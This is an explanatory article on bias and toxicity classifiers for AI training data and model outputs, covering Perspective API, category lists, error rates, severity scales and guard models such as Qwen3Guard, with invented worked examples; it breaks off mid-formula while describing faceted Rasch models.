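# Bias and toxicity classifiers for AI training data and model outputs: categories, severity labels and error rates

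## What bias and toxicity classifiers do, and how their errors are counted

A bias or toxicity classifier is a program that takes a piece of text and returns one or more numbers, each an estimate of whether the text contains a particular kind of harm, such as an insult, a threat or hatred of a religious group. News sites and forums use classifiers to moderate comments. Companies that build large language models (the systems behind chatbots, which learn to write from enormous collections of text) use them too. Before training, a developer can score the collection and delete the texts with high scores. *Data Management For Training Large Language Models* (Wang, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) describes this filtering as usually the last of three cleaning steps, after developers have removed low-quality pages and duplicates. Once a model is in service, a classifier can screen what users type and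 what the model answers. Researchers also use classifiers to evaluate models, by scoring a model's answers to a set of prompts and reporting how many are rated toxic.

The crudest tool is a word list, which flags any text that contains a listed term. A small trained classifier is a statistical model that developers fit to thousands of texts already marked as harmful or harmless. It runs quickly and needs little compute. A guard model is a language model that checks another model's inputs or outputs against a written policy.

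The people who label examples for a trained classifier follow a policy, but the classifier is trained only on the labelled examples. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), it learns the rules indirectly, from the pattern of labels, and must be retrained when the policy changes. The guard model gpt-oss-safeguard takes the policy and the text together, so a developer can rewrite the rules without retraining it, but the model takes more time and computing power to run. OpenAI also reports that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of well-labelled examples can still do better, and in its own products it uses small classifiers to pick out texts about self-harm or biology before a slower model examines them. Most guard models still use fixed lists of harms, according to *Shieldstral* (2026), which presents a small guard model that instead takes a safety question in plain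 words and returns a single score.

### Toxicity, hate speech and social bias

Toxicity is rude, disrespectful or abusive language, whether or not it targets a group. For example, "You are an idiot" is toxic even though it insults one person and doesn't refer to a group.

"Catholics are vermin" is hate speech because it attacks people for a protected characteristic, their religion. The United Nations uses a similar working definition in *Understanding hate speech*, and adds that international human rights law has no universal definition. Under the UN definition, hate speech is directed at people and does not include criticism of religious leaders or of the tenets of a faith. "The doctrine of hell is cruel nonsense" is therefore not hate speech, though a classifier might well score it as rude. In the category list that OpenAI publishes for its moderation service, hateful content about chess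 players counts as harassment rather than hate, because playing chess is not a protected characteristic.

The sentence "Older colleagues are a pleasure to have around, but don't expect them to learn the new software" is politely worded, but it still expresses social bias. Social bias means stereotypes or unequal treatment of a group, and people may express it without being rude. A program built to detect abuse would find very little evidence of it in this sentence. Petery's *Understanding Workplace Ageism* cites meta-analyses of hundreds of studies which found that negative stereotypes about older workers are largely false, and warns that these beliefs can still affect judgments of how well people work and lead to discrimination. Gallegos and colleagues (2023), in *Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models*, define social bias more broadly to include stereotypes, derogatory language, the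 erasure of a group's experience, and unequal access to things like jobs and medical care.

Researchers define "toxicity" and "hate speech" inconsistently. Gallegos and colleagues' list of harms limits "toxicity" to offensive language against a social group, such as "I hate Latinos". *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey that builds on the same list, gives almost the same definition for "hate speech". *Something Just Like TRuST* (2025) includes hate speech in toxicity, along with abusive language and sexual harassment. Two toxicity classifiers can therefore disagree about "You are an idiot" even when both work as intended, so anyone comparing their results needs to know which definition each one uses.

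### Perspective API

Much of this research takes its working definition from Perspective API, which Google and its subsidiary Jigsaw released in February 2017. (An API is an interface through which other software can send requests.) According to Google's launch announcement, *When computers learn to swear*, the developers trained it on hundreds of thousands of comments labelled by human reviewers, and it scored each new comment by its similarity to comments that people had called toxic. It was intended for publishers. The New York Times, which tested an early version, had a team reviewing about 11,000 comments a day and could open only around a tenth of its articles to comments.

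Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one that is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and would probably drive someone out of a discussion. Perspective's main score measures toxicity, and it also offers scores for severe toxicity, insult, profanity, identity attack, threat and sexually explicit language. It is free and covers 18 languages.

In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) found 241 papers that use or study Perspective. Of these, 83 tested Perspective itself, 50 used it to measure online discussion, 29 used it to filter training data, 61 used it to evaluate language models, and 18 were critiques. Perspective's price, speed and backing from Google all encouraged researchers to use it. Hartmann and colleagues argue that habit mattered as much, because once the best-known benchmarks relied on Perspective,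 new studies had to use it too for their results to be comparable.

They also criticise the definition, which ties toxicity to people leaving a conversation. They cite an experiment in which removing toxic posts from social media feeds reduced the time people spent there. Time on a feed is not quite the same as staying in a conversation, so the experiment weakens the premise without refuting it. A clearer problem is that the published definition requires both rudeness and a likely departure, while the instructions for labelling comments accepted either one alone, so Perspective's training labels follow a looser rule than the one its users read.

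Jigsaw will shut down Perspective after 31 December 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Jigsaw says it is ending the service because AI has advanced and demand for a standalone product has fallen, and it offers no direct help with moving to another tool. After that date, nobody can check a published score by sending the text to Perspective. Hartmann and colleagues have partly addressed this by releasing Perspective's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 datasets.

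### From a text to an action

Suppose someone posts "You are an idiot" under a news article. The site's software sends the comment to Perspective, which returns a score between 0 and 1 for each attribute the site requests. The comment may score 0.8 for toxicity, according to an example from Perspective's documentation repeated in *Bubble reachers and uncivil discourse in polarized online public sphere* (2024). It would probably also score high for insult and low for identity attack.

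The site's operators have to choose a threshold, the score at which the software flags a text, and an action to follow. By default, the add-on for comment sections described in The Coral Project's *talk plugin toxic comments* rejects anything that scores above 0.8, so this comment would only just get through. A Perspective plugin for the forum software Discourse instead leaves the post up and alerts the moderators if the score is above a threshold the forum has set. The suggested value in its instructions is above 0.9 for a forum that wants to catch only highly toxic posts.

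Conversation AI, the research effort behind Perspective, advised against using its early models for automated moderation because they made too many errors. It said they would miss kinds of toxicity that were new to them and flag innocent comments that resembled toxic ones. OpenAI's current moderation service returns a score for each of thirteen categories and a yes-or-no flag. OpenAI similarly advises developers to treat the scores as signals for their own policy, not as a decision to block. For instance, a chatbot's refusal to help with a weapon can set off the flag because the refusal mentions the weapon.

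People interpret toxicity scores in incompatible ways. *Bubble reachers and uncivil discourse in polarized online public sphere* says a score of 0.8 means that eight in ten people would find the comment toxic. The plugin settings for Discourse describe a score of 1 as "extremely toxic", which makes the score a measure of severity. OpenAI describes its own scores as the model's confidence that a text belongs in a category. Hartmann and colleagues reject the first two readings for Perspective. They point out that Jigsaw adjusted the scores to a collection in which half the comments were toxic, so a score expresses the model's confidence under that assumption, not the severity of the comment or the level of agreement among readers. This seems the safest reading. It means that a mild insult can score higher than a veiled death threat if the classifier is nearly certain about the insult and undecided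 about the threat.

### Counting right and wrong decisions

The threshold determines which texts the classifier flags. Its decisions can then be compared with the judgments of raters, the people or language models that label texts for training or testing a classifier. The table shows 1,000 texts, 100 of which raters marked as harmful. All the numbers are invented.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
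|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 80 (true positives) | 20 (false negatives) | 100 |
| Harmless | 45 (false positives) | 855 (true negatives) | 900 |
| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

A false positive is a harmless text that the classifier flags, and a false negative is a harmful text that it misses. The false positive rate is the share of harmless texts that it flags, here 45 out of 900, or 5%. The false negative rate is the share of harmful texts that it misses, here 20 out of 100, or 20%. Recall is the share of harmful texts that it catches, here 80 out of 100, or 80%. It equals one minus the false negative rate.

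Precision is the share of flagged texts that are harmful. For the classifier in the table, it is 80 out of 125, or 64%. Precision is easy to confuse with the false positive rate because both concern false alarms. This classifier flags only one in twenty harmless texts, but more than a third of the texts it flags are harmless. The first figure divides the 45 false alarms by all harmless texts, and the second divides them by all flagged texts. A developer can make a tool look better by reporting only the more favorable figure.

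Papers often combine precision and recall into one number, F1, which is twice their product divided by their sum:

F1 = 2 × (0.64 × 0.80) / (0.64 + 0.80) ≈ 0.71

F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is low if either precision or recall is low. It is more informative than accuracy, since a program that flagged nothing would be right about 900 of these 1,000 texts. Hartmann and colleagues cite a study of tweets by members of the US Congress in which Perspective's F1 was at most 0.33 at any threshold. A tool could get that score by catching every relevant tweet and raising four false alarms for each one. But the study's human coders were looking for political incivility, which Perspective was not built to measure, so the poor result is partly due to the researchers' choice of tool.

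The base rate is the share of all texts in a collection that are harmful, which is 10% in the table. Precision depends heavily on it. If only 10 of the 1,000 texts were harmful and the two error rates stayed the same, the classifier would catch 8 of them and wrongly flag about 50 of the 990 harmless ones, so precision would drop to about 14%. If 500 were harmful, it would catch 400 and wrongly flag 25, for a precision of 94%. Precision on a test set that is half toxic is therefore a poor guide to how the tool will do on ordinary text. Hartmann and colleagues remark that no real collection resembles an even split.

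An overall rate can also hide differences between groups. Suppose 100 of the 900 harmless texts mention a disability, and the classifier flags 13 of those and 32 of the other 800. The overall false positive rate is 5%, but it is 13% for texts that mention a disability and 4% for the rest, a group error gap of nine percentage points.

The harm from each type of error depends on how the classifier is used. When a developer filters training data, a false positive removes harmless text before any model can learn from it, whereas a false negative in chatbot screening lets a harmful answer reach a user. Raising the threshold generally reduces false positives but increases false negatives, so a threshold that suits one of these uses may suit the other badly.

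None of these measures shows whether a mistake came from the category list, the severity scale, the raters, the model or the threshold. If a classifier fails to flag the sentence about older colleagues and new software, its category list may have no entry for age, or none for stereotypes. The severity scale, which grades how serious a harm is, may place a polite generalisation below the lowest grade that counts. The raters may have thought the sentence was true and marked it harmless. Or they may have marked it correctly, but the model still gave it a low score because nearly all the harmful examples in its training data contained rude words. Every part may also have worked tolerably well, with the sentence scoring 0.78 on a site whose threshold was 0.8.

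## Which harms and which groups the categories name

Before anyone labels a text or trains a model, somebody has to decide which harms the classifier should look for and which groups it should protect. Better raters or a better model can't fully make up for a harm or group left out at this stage. There is no agreed list of categories. Singh, Doshi and colleagues (2026), in *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator*, present a guard model from Nvidia and remark that every dataset and guard model defines its own.

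### Where the lists come from

Many lists rely on the idea of a protected characteristic, which comes from discrimination law. Article 21 of the *Charter of Fundamental Rights of the European Union* (2016) prohibits discrimination on grounds that include sex, race, religion, disability, age and sexual orientation, and less familiar ones such as property and genetic features. The words "any ground such as" leave the list open. The article builds on an older list in the European Convention on Human Rights, and Eurac Research's *The 21st of all EU-r rights* counts disability and age among the Charter's additions.

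A list of protected groups based on criminal law on hatred can be shorter than one based on equality law. According to training material from ERA, the Academy of European Law, the EU's framework decision against racism and xenophobia covers race, colour, religion, descent, and national or ethnic origin, but not sex, disability or age.

Online platforms also write their own rules, which reflect what they are willing to host. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, counted about 3,000 words of moderation policy at the social network Bluesky, 9,400 at X, 10,600 at TikTok and 26,300 at Meta. Bluesky's moderation service mainly uses nine labels, of which four concern sexual content or nudity and one covers intolerance.

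Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2022) describe an early version of OpenAI's list, with eight categories, in *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*. They say that a universal list is hard to design because the meaning of a sentence depends on its context. For example, "I will kill you" counts as violence under their scheme but may be unobjectionable in a novel. The current list has thirteen categories. The additions cover illicit advice, threatening harassment and two specific kinds of self-harm content. The definition of hate, which referred to "specific chosen groups" in 2022, now names eight characteristics.

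Researchers often base their categories on earlier work. Singh and colleagues adapted theirs from the AEGIS 2.0 dataset and added one for economic harm. Arnett, Jones and colleagues (2024), in *Toxicity of the Commons*, chose kinds of bias that appear frequently in the research literature. This is a reasonable way to avoid arbitrary choices, but a group that early researchers overlooked can stay missing without anyone having decided to exclude it.

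### Six lists compared

Arnett and colleagues built ToxicCommons, a collection of two million labelled passages from old books and newspapers, to help developers filter such text before training. *Towards Safer Pretraining* (Mendu, Yenala and colleagues, 2025) introduces HarmFormer, a classifier that sorts whole web pages. The TRuST dataset, from *Something Just Like TRuST*, combines five earlier datasets into nearly 300,000 texts. Six students labelled about 11,500 of these by hand; trained models labelled the rest. Meta's guard model, described in *Llama Guard 4 12B*, uses a hazard list that follows one from the industry consortium MLCommons.

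The last four columns of the table show whether each list has a separate label for harm to people because of their gender, age, disability or religion. "Named under hate" means the definition of hate mentions the characteristic, but a text receives only the general hate label.

| List | Categories | Gender | Age | Disability | Religion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective, Jigsaw | Six attributes besides overall toxicity: severe toxicity, insult, profanity, identity attack, threat, sexually explicit | No | No | No | No |
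| ToxicCommons, Arnett and colleagues | Race and origin; gender and sexuality; religion; ability; violence and abuse | Merged with sexuality | No | Yes | Yes |
| HarmFormer, Mendu and colleagues | Hate and violence; ideological harm; sexual content; illegal activities; self-inflicted harm | No | No | No | No |
| Moderation service, OpenAI | Harassment and threatening harassment; hate and threatening hate; illicit advice and violent illicit advice; self-harm, self-harm intent and self-harm instructions; sexual content and sexual content involving minors; violence and graphic violence | Named under hate | No | Named under hate | Named under hate |
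| TRuST, *Something Just Like TRuST* | 24 target labels: nine for ethnicity, four for gender (one of them LGBTQ+), three for religion, two for countries, and one each for disability, politics, refugees, the Middle East, other and no target | Yes: woman, man, other gender | No | Yes | Yes: Muslim, Jewish, other religion |
| Llama Guard 4, Meta | Violent crimes; non-violent crimes; sex-related crimes; child sexual exploitation; defamation; specialized advice; privacy; intellectual property; indiscriminate weapons; hate; suicide and self-harm; sexual content; elections; code interpreter abuse | Named under hate | No | Named under hate | Named under hate |

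None of the six has a label for prejudice about age. OpenAI's and Meta's categories for children cover sexual content, not stereotypes about young people. Their hate definitions also omit age, although both include caste, which Article 21 doesn't mention. Discrimination law has evidently influenced these lists, but they don't follow it exactly.

Some companies define the category more loosely. Google Cloud's *Moderate text* has a "derogatory" category for harmful comments about people's identity or protected attributes, without listing the attributes. An insult to pensioners could fall under that definition, but whether the classifier would flag it depends on how its raters understood "identity" and how many such insults they saw.

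### Sorting by harm or by target group

Perspective, HarmFormer, OpenAI's moderation model and Llama Guard 4 sort texts by the kind of harm. This suits a company that wants to treat threats differently from insults, whoever the victim is. But a high hate score doesn't show whether the text attacks Muslims or disabled people, so the developer can't calculate each group's error rates from the scores alone. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) reports performance for each of the thirteen categories. The model gets 0.95 for sexual content and 0.79 for hate on a measure that summarises precision and recall over all thresholds and has a maximum of 1. The document gives no separate figures for hatred of women, disabled people or any religion.

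ToxicCommons sorts text mainly by the group it targets. Developers can therefore see how much religious prejudice a collection contains and set a separate threshold for it. However, abuse that targets no group may not fit any category. "You are an idiot" expresses no bias about race, gender, religion or ability, and it isn't violent, so it should receive the lowest score on all five dimensions.

TRuST avoids this problem by asking separately whether each text is toxic and which group it concerns. More than a third of the hand-labelled texts have no target group, and 38% of those are toxic. The student raters agreed more about the target group (0.66) than about toxicity (0.56), on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

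These extra labels let the researchers compare groups. In their tests, the accuracy of toxicity detection ranged from 41% to 100%, depending on the model and the target group. The extremes deserve some caution because the test set has only 982 texts. Most models did very well on "other gender", but that label covers just two texts. Disability has 37, enough to reveal only a large gap in accuracy.

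### Merged and missing groups

ToxicCommons puts sexism, homophobia, transphobia and sexual harassment under one label. This gives the classifier more examples to learn from, and some abuse concerns both gender and sexuality. But a merged label can hide poor performance on the less common kinds of abuse. Suppose a test set has 80 sexist passages and 20 homophobic ones, and a classifier catches 72 of the first and 8 of the second. Recall for the merged label is 80%, although the classifier misses 60% of the homophobic passages.

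TRuST also groups LGBTQ+ people under gender in its broad categories, but gives them a separate label in its detailed list. A researcher can combine the detailed labels later if there are too few examples, but would have to go back to the texts to split a merged label.

Leaving a group out altogether has a stronger effect. If an old newspaper in the collection says, "No clerk over fifty can learn a new system, and a sensible firm will replace him," a rater who follows the ToxicCommons list has nowhere to record the prejudice. The closest dimension, ability, covers bias about physical, mental or intellectual ability, but the writer singles out these clerks for their age. The passage therefore gets the lowest score on every dimension, and the classifier learns to treat similar passages as harmless.

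When a category list omits a group, the usual tests won't detect the resulting false negatives. Suppose the list omits age, and a collection contains 100 harmful passages, ten of them ageist. The classifier catches the other 90. Raters who use the same list mark the ten ageist passages as harmless, so measured recall is 100%. Under a list that includes age, recall is 90% overall and zero for ageist passages. If the classifier flagged one of the ten, the raters would count it as a false positive. Lowering the threshold won't help much, because the model was trained on labels that don't distinguish ageist passages from ordinary ones.

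TRuST also omits age, but its raters can mark the sentence about clerks as toxic, since negative stereotypes count as toxic whatever the group, and then choose "other" as its target. A classifier could therefore learn to flag the sentence. But the "other" category would also contain attacks on many other groups, so researchers could not calculate an error rate for texts about age.

A test by Mendu and colleagues gives some idea of how much a short list of categories can miss. They ran Perspective on 491 web pages that two experts had labelled under HarmFormer's five harms. Perspective caught 51% of the toxic pages, and 80% of the pages it flagged were toxic. The five harms include health disinformation and guides to financial fraud, which Perspective does not score. These missing categories probably explain only part of the low recall, because the pages were much longer than the comments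 Perspective usually handles and the researchers had to cut them into 500-character pieces.

### Texts about more than one group

TRuST allows one target group per text. If a text attacks several groups, raters choose the dominant one, or "other" if none is dominant. "Keep Jewish and Muslim families out of this town" would therefore be labeled "other" and not counted as an attack on Jews or Muslims. Raters were also told to choose "politics" whenever a text named a politician or party, and to record no target group for an attack on a private individual, even one who seemed to belong to a group. Under these rules, sexist abuse of a woman senator counts as politics and is excluded from the error rates for texts about women.

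Other developers let a text have several labels. Hive's *Text Moderation* describes a classifier that judges sexual content, hate, violence and other harms separately, so one message can fall into all of them. ToxicCommons gives each passage five separate scores, so an insult to Muslim women could register under both religion and gender, but the sentence about Jewish and Muslim families would still get only one religion score.

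Even a separate score for each group may not capture prejudice against people who belong to both. A stereotype about Black women may not simply combine one about Black people with one about women. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models*, say fairness datasets need better coverage of combinations of groups. They describe tests that compare sentences like "I am a Black woman and I love this song" with the same sentence about a white man. If a classifier scores the two differently, the cause could be race, gender or the combination.

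Separating these causes takes four sentences. Suppose a toxicity classifier scores the sentence about a white man 0.10, the one about a Black man 0.20, the one about a white woman 0.15 and the one about a Black woman 0.60. Race alone adds 0.10 and gender alone adds 0.05, so the two together should produce a score of about 0.25. The remaining 0.35 comes from the combination, and tests that use only the first three sentences would miss it because they vary race and gender separately. These numbers are invented, but Markov and colleagues report that an earlier version of OpenAI's classifier labeled the bare phrase "black women." hateful with high confidence.

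### When a score measures something else

A test's construct is the thing it is supposed to measure. Construct mismatch occurs when researchers use a score for one construct to measure another, such as a toxicity score to measure hate speech or social bias. A friendly message full of swear words may get a high toxicity score although it contains no hatred, while a polite but biased remark about older colleagues and new software may get a low one.

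Hartmann and colleagues found that some researchers use Perspective's toxicity score to study toxic language, as Jigsaw intended. Others use its identity attack score as a stand-in for hate speech, and usually acknowledge the difference. Hartmann and colleagues object most to researchers who use the toxicity score to study hate speech, political incivility or language model safety without mentioning that it measures something else.

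The best-documented example is Gervais and colleagues' study of political incivility in congressional tweets, in which Perspective's F1 was only 0.33 at the best threshold. Too many tweets that the coders considered civil scored higher than tweets they considered uncivil. A politician can, for instance, accuse an opponent of betraying the country in polite language. F1 also tends to be low when the texts of interest are rare, so 0.33 is not a direct measure of how different toxicity and incivility are, but it is still good evidence against using a toxicity score to measure incivility.

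Perspective also did badly on TRuST, whose broader definition of toxicity includes negative stereotypes. After the researchers tuned the threshold, Perspective classified about half of the texts correctly, with an F1 of 0.59. A program that flagged every text would have reached about 0.64, since 47% of the test texts were toxic. A language model wrote 40% of them for a dataset that focuses on implicit hatred, so many probably lacked the rude words that Perspective responds to. Models trained on TRuST's labels reached an F1 of up to 0.79.

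However, a classifier built to detect a specific harm isn't necessarily good at detecting it. Hartmann and colleagues also cite tests on real-world posts in which Perspective was very poor at detecting hate speech but still outperformed academic models built to detect it.

### Supplying the definition at the time of use

Some guard models, such as gpt-oss-safeguard, read a written policy along with each text, so they don't need a fixed list of categories. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 has a default list of harms but also accepts a custom policy in ordinary prose. *SingGuard* (2026) describes a guard model with a default list of more than 80 detailed risks. Developers can use part of the list, narrow or broaden its rules, or add new ones.

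If the policy omits a category such as age, the developer can add a sentence saying that stereotypes about older or younger people count as harmful, without first collecting thousands of labelled examples. They still need some examples to check that the model applies the new rule correctly.

Majumdar and colleagues tested this approach on posts from Bluesky, which they labelled themselves under the platform's rules. On 1,000 random posts, the best model, Gemini 3.5, reached an F1 of 0.60 with the full written policy, compared with 0.22 for Bluesky's existing moderation system. Most of the gain came from recall. The existing system caught 12% of the harmful posts and made no false alarms, while Gemini caught 67%, and 55% of the posts it flagged were harmful. Only 27 of the random posts were harmful, so a few different decisions would noticeably change these figures. Many of Bluesky's labels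 concern sexual or graphic material, so the overall result doesn't show how well the models recognise prejudice against a particular group.

When the models received only the names and short descriptions of the labels, they flagged far more posts than the human raters did. Adding detailed rules and exceptions roughly halved the number of flags and raised F1 by up to 25%. The researchers took these details from Hive, whose software Bluesky uses for some labels, because Bluesky doesn't publish the rules for its human moderators.

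Even so, a detailed policy doesn't settle every case. Two of the models, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5, sometimes disagreed about whether a post was rude or acceptable. Gemma tended to cite the definition of rudeness, while Qwen tended to cite the exceptions to it. Each model also cited only about half of the policy's 177 rules when explaining its decisions on a set of posts that Bluesky had already moderated.

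Some guard models don't adapt well to a new policy, so a developer can't assume that a guard model will follow a new definition pasted into it. A version of Llama Guard, which Meta trained on a fixed list of hazards, scored an F1 of 0.14 on the random posts, against 0.44 for the general model that Meta built it from. It still scored lower when given Bluesky's full policy.

Hartmann and colleagues raise a different objection, that a written policy lets whoever writes it choose the definition. They add that developers keep no better records of changes to these policies than they did of changes to earlier models. Someone also has to choose the definition for a fixed list, but that is the company or research group that trained the classifier, whereas a written policy lets every developer who uses the guard model choose a different one. A developer could delete disability from the protected characteristics,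 and the model might then correctly classify a demeaning stereotype about disabled people as complying with the policy. Two companies could also publish results from the same guard model that aren't comparable, because their policies differ.

An advantage of a written policy is that outsiders can read it if the developer publishes it. Hartmann and colleagues want researchers to disclose the prompts and settings of any language model they use to judge toxicity. Disclosure would show how definitions differ, but it wouldn't stop a developer from choosing a narrow definition.

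## Severity labels: the scales and who assigns them

A novel with one sly remark about priests and a pamphlet that urges a town to drive out its Catholics would both get a "yes" for religious bias. A developer who deletes every passage marked "yes" would lose the novel's remark along with the pamphlet. Severity labels, which rate how serious the bias is, let the developer treat the two differently. But severity has no standard unit, and scales that look alike can measure different things.

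### The ToxicCommons grades

Arnett and colleagues grade each passage in ToxicCommons from 0 to 3 on each of five dimensions. The examples in this table are invented.

| Grade | Meaning | Example for religion |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Mentions stereotypes or violence objectively, without promoting them | "The pamphlet accused Catholics of plotting against the king." |
| 1 | Implies a biased belief or hints at violence, without saying so openly | "He was a Catholic, but I found him honest." |
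| 2 | Clearly states a biased belief, but not very aggressively and without trying to spread it | "Catholics can't think for themselves." |
| 3 | Overtly promotes hatred, the exclusion of a group or the superiority of another; calls for violence; or makes a persuasive case for a stereotype | "Catholics are vermin, and no decent town should let them stay." |

Arnett and colleagues chose four grades because they planned to have a language model do most of the grading. They thought a yes-or-no label was too coarse for historical texts, a longer scale would be too hard to explain to a model, and a model couldn't produce a continuous score.

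As worded, grade 3 covers both a call to kill members of a group and a well-argued stereotype about them. The description of grade 2 covers only biased beliefs, so a rater grading violence has to guess what counts as a 2.

### Turning five grades into one decision

Arnett and colleagues add up a passage's five grades to decide how to treat it. They leave the passage unchanged if the total is 3 or less and no single grade is a 3. A total of 4 to 6, or a single grade of 3 with zeros elsewhere, counts as mild toxicity, and Meta's language model Llama 3.1 writes a content warning to accompany the passage. A passage with a total of 7 or more counts as toxic, and Llama rewrites it to remove the prejudice while keeping as much of the style as possible.

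The software company Weights & Biases offers a scorer that uses the same five dimensions and grades but a different rule for flagging text. According to Weights & Biases' *Toxicity Scorer*, the scorer flags a text if any grade is at least 2 or the total is at least 5. The table lists the grades in the order race, gender, religion, ability, violence.

| Grades | Total | Arnett and colleagues | Weights & Biases |
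|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 3, 0, 0 | 3 | Mild | Flagged |
| 2, 2, 2, 1, 0 | 7 | Toxic | Flagged |
| 3, 0, 0, 0, 3 | 6 | Mild | Flagged |
| 2, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 2 | No treatment | Flagged |
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 0 | 4 | Mild | Not flagged |

The sentence that calls Catholics vermin could be an example of the first row, which counts as mild even though the hatred of one religion is overt. The second row, which counts as toxic, could be an old travel book whose author states that the local people are lazy, their women unfit for business and their religion mere superstition, and hints that the disabled are a burden, but never openly calls for hatred. Even a passage that promotes racial hatred and also calls for violence, as in the third row, is only mild.

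These results follow from adding the grades. The grades rank texts, but nobody has shown that the step from 0 to 1 is as large as the step from 2 to 3. Adding them treats the steps as equal, so hints of prejudice against several groups can score higher than open hatred of one. An author who hates only one group can score at most 3, however extreme the hatred.

Arnett and colleagues made the rule lenient on purpose. Both the language model and Celadon, the small classifier they trained on its grades, can score a passage as more harmful than it is, and historical text is too scarce to waste. They let a lone 2 pass for the same reason. That makes sense if the 2 is a mistake, but passages that deserve a 2 contain openly stated prejudice, and they pass untouched too. They say other developers should adjust the cut-offs to their own needs.

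The Weights & Biases rule catches overt hatred of a single group, but the last row shows that it isn't stricter in every case. Weights & Biases gives the original cut-offs as 3 for a single grade and 7 for the total, and says it lowered them to reduce false positives and improve recall. Lowering both cut-offs can improve recall but can't reduce false positives.

### Discussing a harm and promoting it

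Mendu and colleagues use three labels, Safe, Topical and Toxic, for each of the five harms HarmFormer detects. A Safe page has nothing to do with the harm. A Topical page discusses it without promoting it, like a history of riots, clinical guidelines for eating disorders or a tutorial on ethical hacking. A Toxic page promotes the harm or helps people commit it, like a forum that encourages anorexia or a detailed guide to financial fraud.

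Mendu and colleagues say the labels capture both intent and severity, but the line between Topical and Toxic mostly concerns intent. A survivor's account of a massacre can be Topical even if it is horrifying, and instructions for self-harm are Toxic even if they are calmly written. In the three web collections they analysed, 2.1% to 4.1% of pages were Toxic and 3.4% to 10.6% were Topical, so a training data filter that confused the two could easily remove more useful pages than harmful ones.

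The difficult cases are pages that report hateful statements without endorsing them, such as a news article made up largely of quotations from a racist speech. Mendu and colleagues attribute many of the errors on hate and violence to such pages. The two experts who labelled the 491 test pages had an agreement of 0.77. The TRuST students had an agreement of 0.56 on toxicity, but they labelled different texts and answered a different question.

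Severity scales also differ on counterspeech, which answers or condemns hatred. Mendu and colleagues place it under Topical. On Hive's commercial scale, which also runs from 0 to 3, a statement that denounces slurs can be level 1, but it is level 2 if it repeats the slur. Level 2 also includes the claim that homosexuality is a sin. A site that removes everything from level 2 upwards would therefore remove both that claim and a gay person's objection to a slur, if the objection repeats the slur.

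Hive's scale makes more sense as a guide to what a site might not want to show. Hive notes that level 1 hate content is generally unsuitable for children, and a neutral report of a shooting is level 1 for violence. "Someone should shoot him" is level 2, and a direct and serious threat to shoot someone is level 3. For spam, phone numbers and a few other categories, Hive uses only levels 0 and 3, where 3 means that the content is present. Sorting messages from all categories by level would therefore rank advertisements equally with death threats.

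### Labels for disputed cases

The guard model Qwen3Guard has a different kind of middle label. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a "controversial" label, between safe and unsafe, for content whose harmfulness depends on context or on the service's policy. *SalamahBench* (2026), a safety test for Arabic language models, uses Qwen3Guard to judge the models' safety.

"Controversial" sounds as if people had argued over the texts, but the Qwen Team produced most of these labels with models:

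1. They divided their training examples into two halves.
2. On the first half they trained two models with different proportions of safe and unsafe examples, so that one flagged texts readily and the other sparingly.
3. Both models labelled the second half. Where they disagreed, the text became controversial.
4. The team then swapped the halves and repeated the process.

The middle label therefore marks texts near the models' dividing line. People will disagree about some of these texts, but others may just be unusual, badly worded, or written in a language with few training examples. A serious threat in unfamiliar slang could be labeled controversial because only one model detected it.

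Developers can run Qwen3Guard in a strict mode, which treats controversial texts as unsafe, or a loose mode, which treats them as safe. On a set of real chatbot requests, the largest version has an F1 of 0.69 in strict mode and 0.83 in loose mode. On another test set, Aegis, it has an F1 of 0.91 in strict mode and 0.76 in loose mode. The people who labelled these test sets evidently used different thresholds for what counts as unsafe. This is good evidence that a third label is useful. However, the team reports an average F1 of 0.90 over seven English test sets after choosing the better mode for each one, which inflates the result. Using either mode throughout would give an average of about 0.86, slightly below the 0.87 of a rival guard model, PolyGuard.

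### Why a Perspective score is not a severity grade

A Perspective score is the model's confidence that a comment is toxic, so a score of 0.5 doesn't mean the comment is half as toxic as one that scores 1. Documentation hosted by Modsys, apparently copied from Perspective's own, advises large teams of moderators to spend extra time on comments that score between 0.3 and 0.7, because the model is uncertain about them.

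Researchers can lose information about severity when they convert ratings into labels. Civil Comments contains about two million news comments that crowd workers rated as very toxic, toxic, hard to say or not toxic. In *“You” Is Not Toxic*, Yue and Vance (2026) count a comment as toxic if at least half of its raters chose "toxic" or "very toxic". If ten people rate one comment toxic and ten rate another very toxic, both comments get the same label. Training on such labels gives a classifier no direct signal to score the second comment higher.

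Perspective has a separate score for severe toxicity, but it gives only the model's estimate of how likely a comment is to be severely toxic, not how severe the toxicity is.

In practice the scores do contain some information about severity. *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory* (Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues, 2020) compared Jigsaw's toxicity score with a severity scale for hate speech derived from human ratings. The correlation was 0.66, where 1 would be a perfect linear match. The identity attack score sounds closer to hate speech, but its correlation was only 0.42. Models trained on the study's own ratings reached 0.84. The comparison favours those models because they learned from the same scale used to test them, but it suggests that anyone who needs to measure severity should collect ratings of severity.

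### Estimating the text and the rater together

Kennedy and colleagues wanted a scale on which equal steps represent equal differences, as on a thermometer. They first sketched eight levels: support for genocide (5), violence (4), dehumanisation (3), hostility (2), bias (1), neutral remarks (0), counterspeech (−1) and supportive speech (−2). "Catholics are vermin" would be about a 3 because it compares people to animals. Raters answered ten graded questions about each comment, on matters such as insult, respect and violence, rather than placing it on the scale themselves. A statistical model then combined their answers.

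Test designers use Rasch models to estimate how able each pupil is and how hard each question is from the same set of answers. The "faceted" version also estimates how the marker behaves. For hate speech it takes this form:

log(pₖ / pₖ₋₁) = θₙ − δᵢ − αⱼ − τₖ

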